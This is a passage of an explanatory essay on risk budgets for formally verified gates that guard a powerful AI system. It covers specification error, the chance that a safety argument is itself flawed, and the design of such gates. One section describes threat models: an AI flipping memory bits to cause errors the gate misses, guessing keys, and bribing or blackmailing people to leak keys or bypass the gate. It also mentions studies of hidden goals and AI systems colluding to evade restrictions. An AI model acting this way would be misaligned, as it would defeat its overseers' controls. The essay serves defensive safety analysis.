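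| A random fault passes the check | 4.5 errors a year, with a code 1,000 times worse than theory | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Measured rate, argued detection |
| One cause produces an error and also disables the shutdown | 4.5 errors a year, with a 10⁻⁵ chance each | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Judged |
| Someone has tampered with the gate | No defensible figure | P(tampering) | Unknown |
| Total | | 0.0105 + P(tampering) | |

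The total is more than 10,000 times the target, even without tampering. The specification and world model account for 95% of the known part. Random faults, which have the best data, account for less than a hundred-millionth of it.

Better hardware alone would not meet the target, because even without the first line, the known part of the total would be about 500 times too high, mostly from the processor design. The figure for design errors is also hard to support, since 1,000 processors would take 114 years to log a billion hours. Those hours would have to come from other users who run the same program on the same chip.

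The figure of one in 100 for the specification is probably too low for a general-purpose AI. Rushby's 10⁻⁴ applies to a small monitor, such as one that checks whether a valve is closed. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell says that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard to define precisely for AI. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that an approximate measure of harm may work well in ordinary situations but fail once an AI optimises against it, so a more capable system needs a more accurate specification.

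As with the chips, a small chance of error in the world model accumulates over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. A policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps then has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of staying safe in the real world. If the AI acts once a second for a year, n is about 31.5 million, and ε must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to meet the target. Engineers can test a chip's behaviour at that level indirectly, through the mathematics of a code, but no comparable method exists for a model of how people and economies respond to an AI.

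An assessor could lower the figure in the first line by arguing that most flaws in a specification wouldn't cause a catastrophe. If only one in 1,000 did, the figure would fall to 10⁻⁵, which is still ten times the whole target. The assessor would also need evidence from outside the proof to justify this reduction.

The claim that random faults in the gate add less than 10⁻¹⁰ a year to the risk is defensible if the coding works roughly as the theory predicts and shutdown is safe, but there is no defensible basis for claiming that the whole system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

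### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even if every line were tiny, the budget itself could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters for very small estimates. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. The earlier two-case formula for P(unsafe) then becomes

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

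A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if the report has no serious flaw. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in 1,000. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

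A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies in which 1% to 2% of drug doses were wrong, even though the arithmetic was simple and lives depended on it. People who write risk assessments have more time to check their work, but they probably don't make thousands of times fewer mistakes.

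A particle collider at Brookhaven is a closer comparison. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into more of it, and physicists calculated that the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. The corrected estimate was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year, but nobody knew that during those five years.

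Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. In a hardware budget, the theory is the physics of chips, the model includes the fault model, and the calculation is the sum of the budget's entries. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objects that a revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. For an ordinary computer, such an error of theory seems the least likely of the three. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

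Errors in the model are a much greater concern. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million. Airbus's fault tree for the A330 had the same kind of gap, with no branch for badly timed spikes from one data unit.

Ord and colleagues argue that if a risk estimate close to zero is flawed, it is probably too low, because almost any other value is higher. They accept that their own paper may also contain a flaw, but show that even someone who is 90% sure the paper is wrong should raise an estimate of 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷.

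*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts. It cites a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. A judge can't evaluate such a figure without also asking how likely it is to be wrong, and the chance of error must be vastly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

The residual-trust budget above partly addresses the objection because it includes lines for a wrong specification and a faulty proof. But no argument can fully allow for its own failure. If an assessor adds a line of 10⁻³ for a mistake in the budget itself, the total rises from 1.05% to 1.15%, which hardly matters. Adding the same line to a budget that just met the one-in-a-million target would raise its total about a thousandfold. Even if only one such mistake in 1,000 led to catastrophe, that total would still double.

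Independent arguments can reduce this doubt. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three, with each later argument covering cases in which the earlier ones fail. The first was that any small black hole would evaporate. The second was that one that didn't would probably keep its electric charge, so the evidence from cosmic rays would apply to it. The third was that a stable, neutral black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

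For an AI system, a second team could design another gate with its own specification and processors. If each gate's safety argument had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw and the flaws were independent, the chance that both arguments were seriously flawed would be one in a million. If 1% of flaws were common to both, that chance would be about 11 times as high. A shared specification would be the most obvious source of common flaws, so the second team shouldn't simply copy the first team's definition of harm.

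### Learning without a catastrophe

Aviation can check its estimates against tens of millions of flight hours, but an AI system that could end civilisation has no such record, and nobody can safely collect one. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gives this as the reason for studying simulated failures in contained environments. The simulations cover warning signs such as hidden goals and several AI systems cooperating to get around restrictions. They can show whether one model is more worrying than another, but not the rate of the real event.

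Survival so far is also weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because anyone who looks for evidence will find that the Earth still exists, even in a universe where most planets like it have been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom found this gap in the Brookhaven argument.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people often have to make decisions using rough probabilities from experts. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on. When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options and also needs justification. This is a good defence of using expert estimates in a decision to delay or stop, because even if an estimate of 10% is 100 times too high, the risk is still 0.1%, far above any proposed target. But it does little to support a claim that the risk is below one in a million, where an error of the same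 size could reverse the decision.

The lack of a record also affects some lines of the budget more than others. Operators can count silent errors, failed checks and unplanned stops every day, and Ord and colleagues recommend using small, common failures to test a model that predicts rare, large ones. The worked budget predicts about 4.5 silent errors a year in the gate. If the gate's checks recorded 15 in the first year, the chance of seeing at least that many at the assumed rate would be about 1 in 14,000, so someone should revise the fault model before trusting any of the smaller numbers. A normal count wouldn't confirm the specification line, because that line predicts nothing operators can count.

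### Faults that a capable system looks for

Engineers who use failure rates assume that the timing and location of faults don't depend on the system's goals. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this assumption is unsafe for a highly capable AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful system may find that way and, if it is malicious, will use it.

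Their argument is about a mathematical model of the computer. The claim "this chip never makes an error" is false of physical hardware, so no valid proof can establish it. Whether the AI can exploit hardware errors depends on how much it can influence them. Knowing that cosmic rays sometimes flip bits doesn't help a system that can't control where they strike. But a program can flip bits in some memory chips by repeatedly reading nearby rows, and a system allowed to run its own code on the gate's processors could try this until it caused a useful error.

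The budget's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ would then no longer apply, because a system that could choose the error would choose one that the code misses. The budget's entry for design errors would not hold either, since a billion hours of ordinary inputs are little evidence about inputs that an adversary has searched for.

Designers can reduce the AI's influence over the gate by making the gate run only a fixed checking program, accept only proofs of limited length in a simple format, and use its own power supply and memory. Tegmark and Omohundro also want sensors for temperature, radiation, electric fields and other signs of attack, with proofs that the sensors detect every physically possible attempt. If a sensor detected tampering, the hardware would erase its secret keys. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker with enough energy can destroy any device, and that self-destructing parts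 make the system easier to disable.

Secret random numbers can restore a probability that doesn't depend on the AI's skill at reasoning. Suppose machinery obeys a command only if it carries a checksum that the gate calculated with a secret 47-bit key. A single guess at the key has about a 1 in 140 trillion chance of being right. A system making a million guesses a second would still have a 22% chance of finding the key within a year, so the machinery should lock after a few wrong guesses, or the designers should use a much longer key.

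The probability applies only while the key remains secret. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and someone who knows the key could reveal it. The budget therefore needs a separate line for the risk that the AI reaches or bypasses the gate. Like tampering, this risk has no defensible figure at present. Separating the gate from the AI can reduce it, but failure data can't show by how much.

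### What a number does to the people who use it

A precise total can make people more confident than the evidence warrants. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. In the worked budget, an assessor who lowered the judged chance of a wrong specification from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷ could remove 95% of the known risk from the total without changing the system.

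The choice of baseline can also hide risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that many AI developers measure marginal risk, the increase over a baseline that may be their own previous model or a competitor's. If each of ten successive models carried 10% more risk than the last, every increase might look acceptable, but the tenth would be 2.6 times as risky as the original. A budget with an absolute target avoids this problem, as long as nobody raises the target with each release.

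Someone who approves an AI system in effect accepts some level of risk, even without putting a number on it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they will take. Dalrymple and colleagues write that probabilistic safety assessment in other industries requires developers to state every assumption, so that regulators and the public can challenge it. According to CFG, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. The company whose product is under review shouldn't set that level itself.

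A budget can also help developers decide where to direct effort. In the worked budget, spending more on error-correcting memory would change the total by less than one part in 100 million. A developer might still be tempted to do it, because engineers know how and can measure the improvement. The same money would do more good if it paid for people to challenge the specification, or for independent tests of whether anything can bypass the gate.

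All the entries are upper bounds, so if the total is 1%, the real risk may be far lower. But Dalrymple and colleagues place the burden of demonstrating safety on the developer once a system is dangerous enough. Under that rule, a regulator can refuse permission because the developer hasn't shown that the risk is below the target. A total below the target shouldn't lead to automatic approval, because the entries based on judgment may be too optimistic and the budget may have left something out. Since a low total doesn't guarantee permission, developers also have less incentive to produce one.

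As another protection, Ord and colleagues suggest that one team try to make an objective assessment while a second tries to demonstrate a danger, with the teams repeatedly criticising each other's work. For a hardware budget, the second team should be free to attack the gate physically and to propose items the budget omits, and it shouldn't have to estimate a probability before reporting a problem.

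### When proofs become cheap

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon write the code and proofs their plan needs. Progress on code came first. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British government research programme, Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but that the ability to check whether it is correct has fallen behind. The programme aims to close that gap with tools that would let large groups of agents produce formally verified software and hardware designs much faster.

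Agents that make proofs easier to produce could remove several hardware and software assumptions. They could verify the start-up code and assembly code that seL4's main proof assumes is correct, or a small processor core for the gate. They could also prove that the gate tolerates more kinds of fault, where the number of cases had made the work too laborious for people. If these proofs cut the budget's line for proofs and tools to 10⁻⁵ and its line for processor design to 10⁻⁴, the known total would fall only from 1.05% to 1.02%. The specification would account for 98% of that total.

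Ammann reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. As more is verified, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit those carefully. AI can help with this. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise a proposed specification and to find situations in which two versions disagree, so that people could decide which version matches what they want. Proving hundreds of expected consequences of a specification once took too much work for most projects, but it may become routine.

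If the same AI writes the specification, the program and the proof, and it misunderstands what people mean by harm, all three may contain the same mistake and still be consistent with each other. Tegmark and Omohundro would keep specifications under human control and would never let the AI write the proof checker. A checker can be small enough for people to read, and they mention one with only 300 lines.

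Random hardware faults also matter again when proofs are very long. At the ByteDance rate, a check that takes 10,000 chip-hours has about a 0.5% chance of a silent error. Most such errors would probably make the checker reject a valid proof, which only wastes time. An error that made it accept an invalid proof would be more serious, and that risk easily justifies repeating the check on a different type of processor.

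Someone must then show that the proof applies to the system actually in use. Ammann notes that a regulator needs good reason to believe this. For an AI system, this means confirming which program, weights and chips are running. Even a mathematically perfect proof can't supply that evidence, however easily an AI produces it.

The British programme originally planned to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme has shifted toward securing software, hardware and infrastructure. Risk budgets for these narrower systems should be easier to justify, because it is much simpler to specify that nobody can log in without a valid password, or that a DNA synthesiser must never make certain sequences, than that an AI must do no harm.
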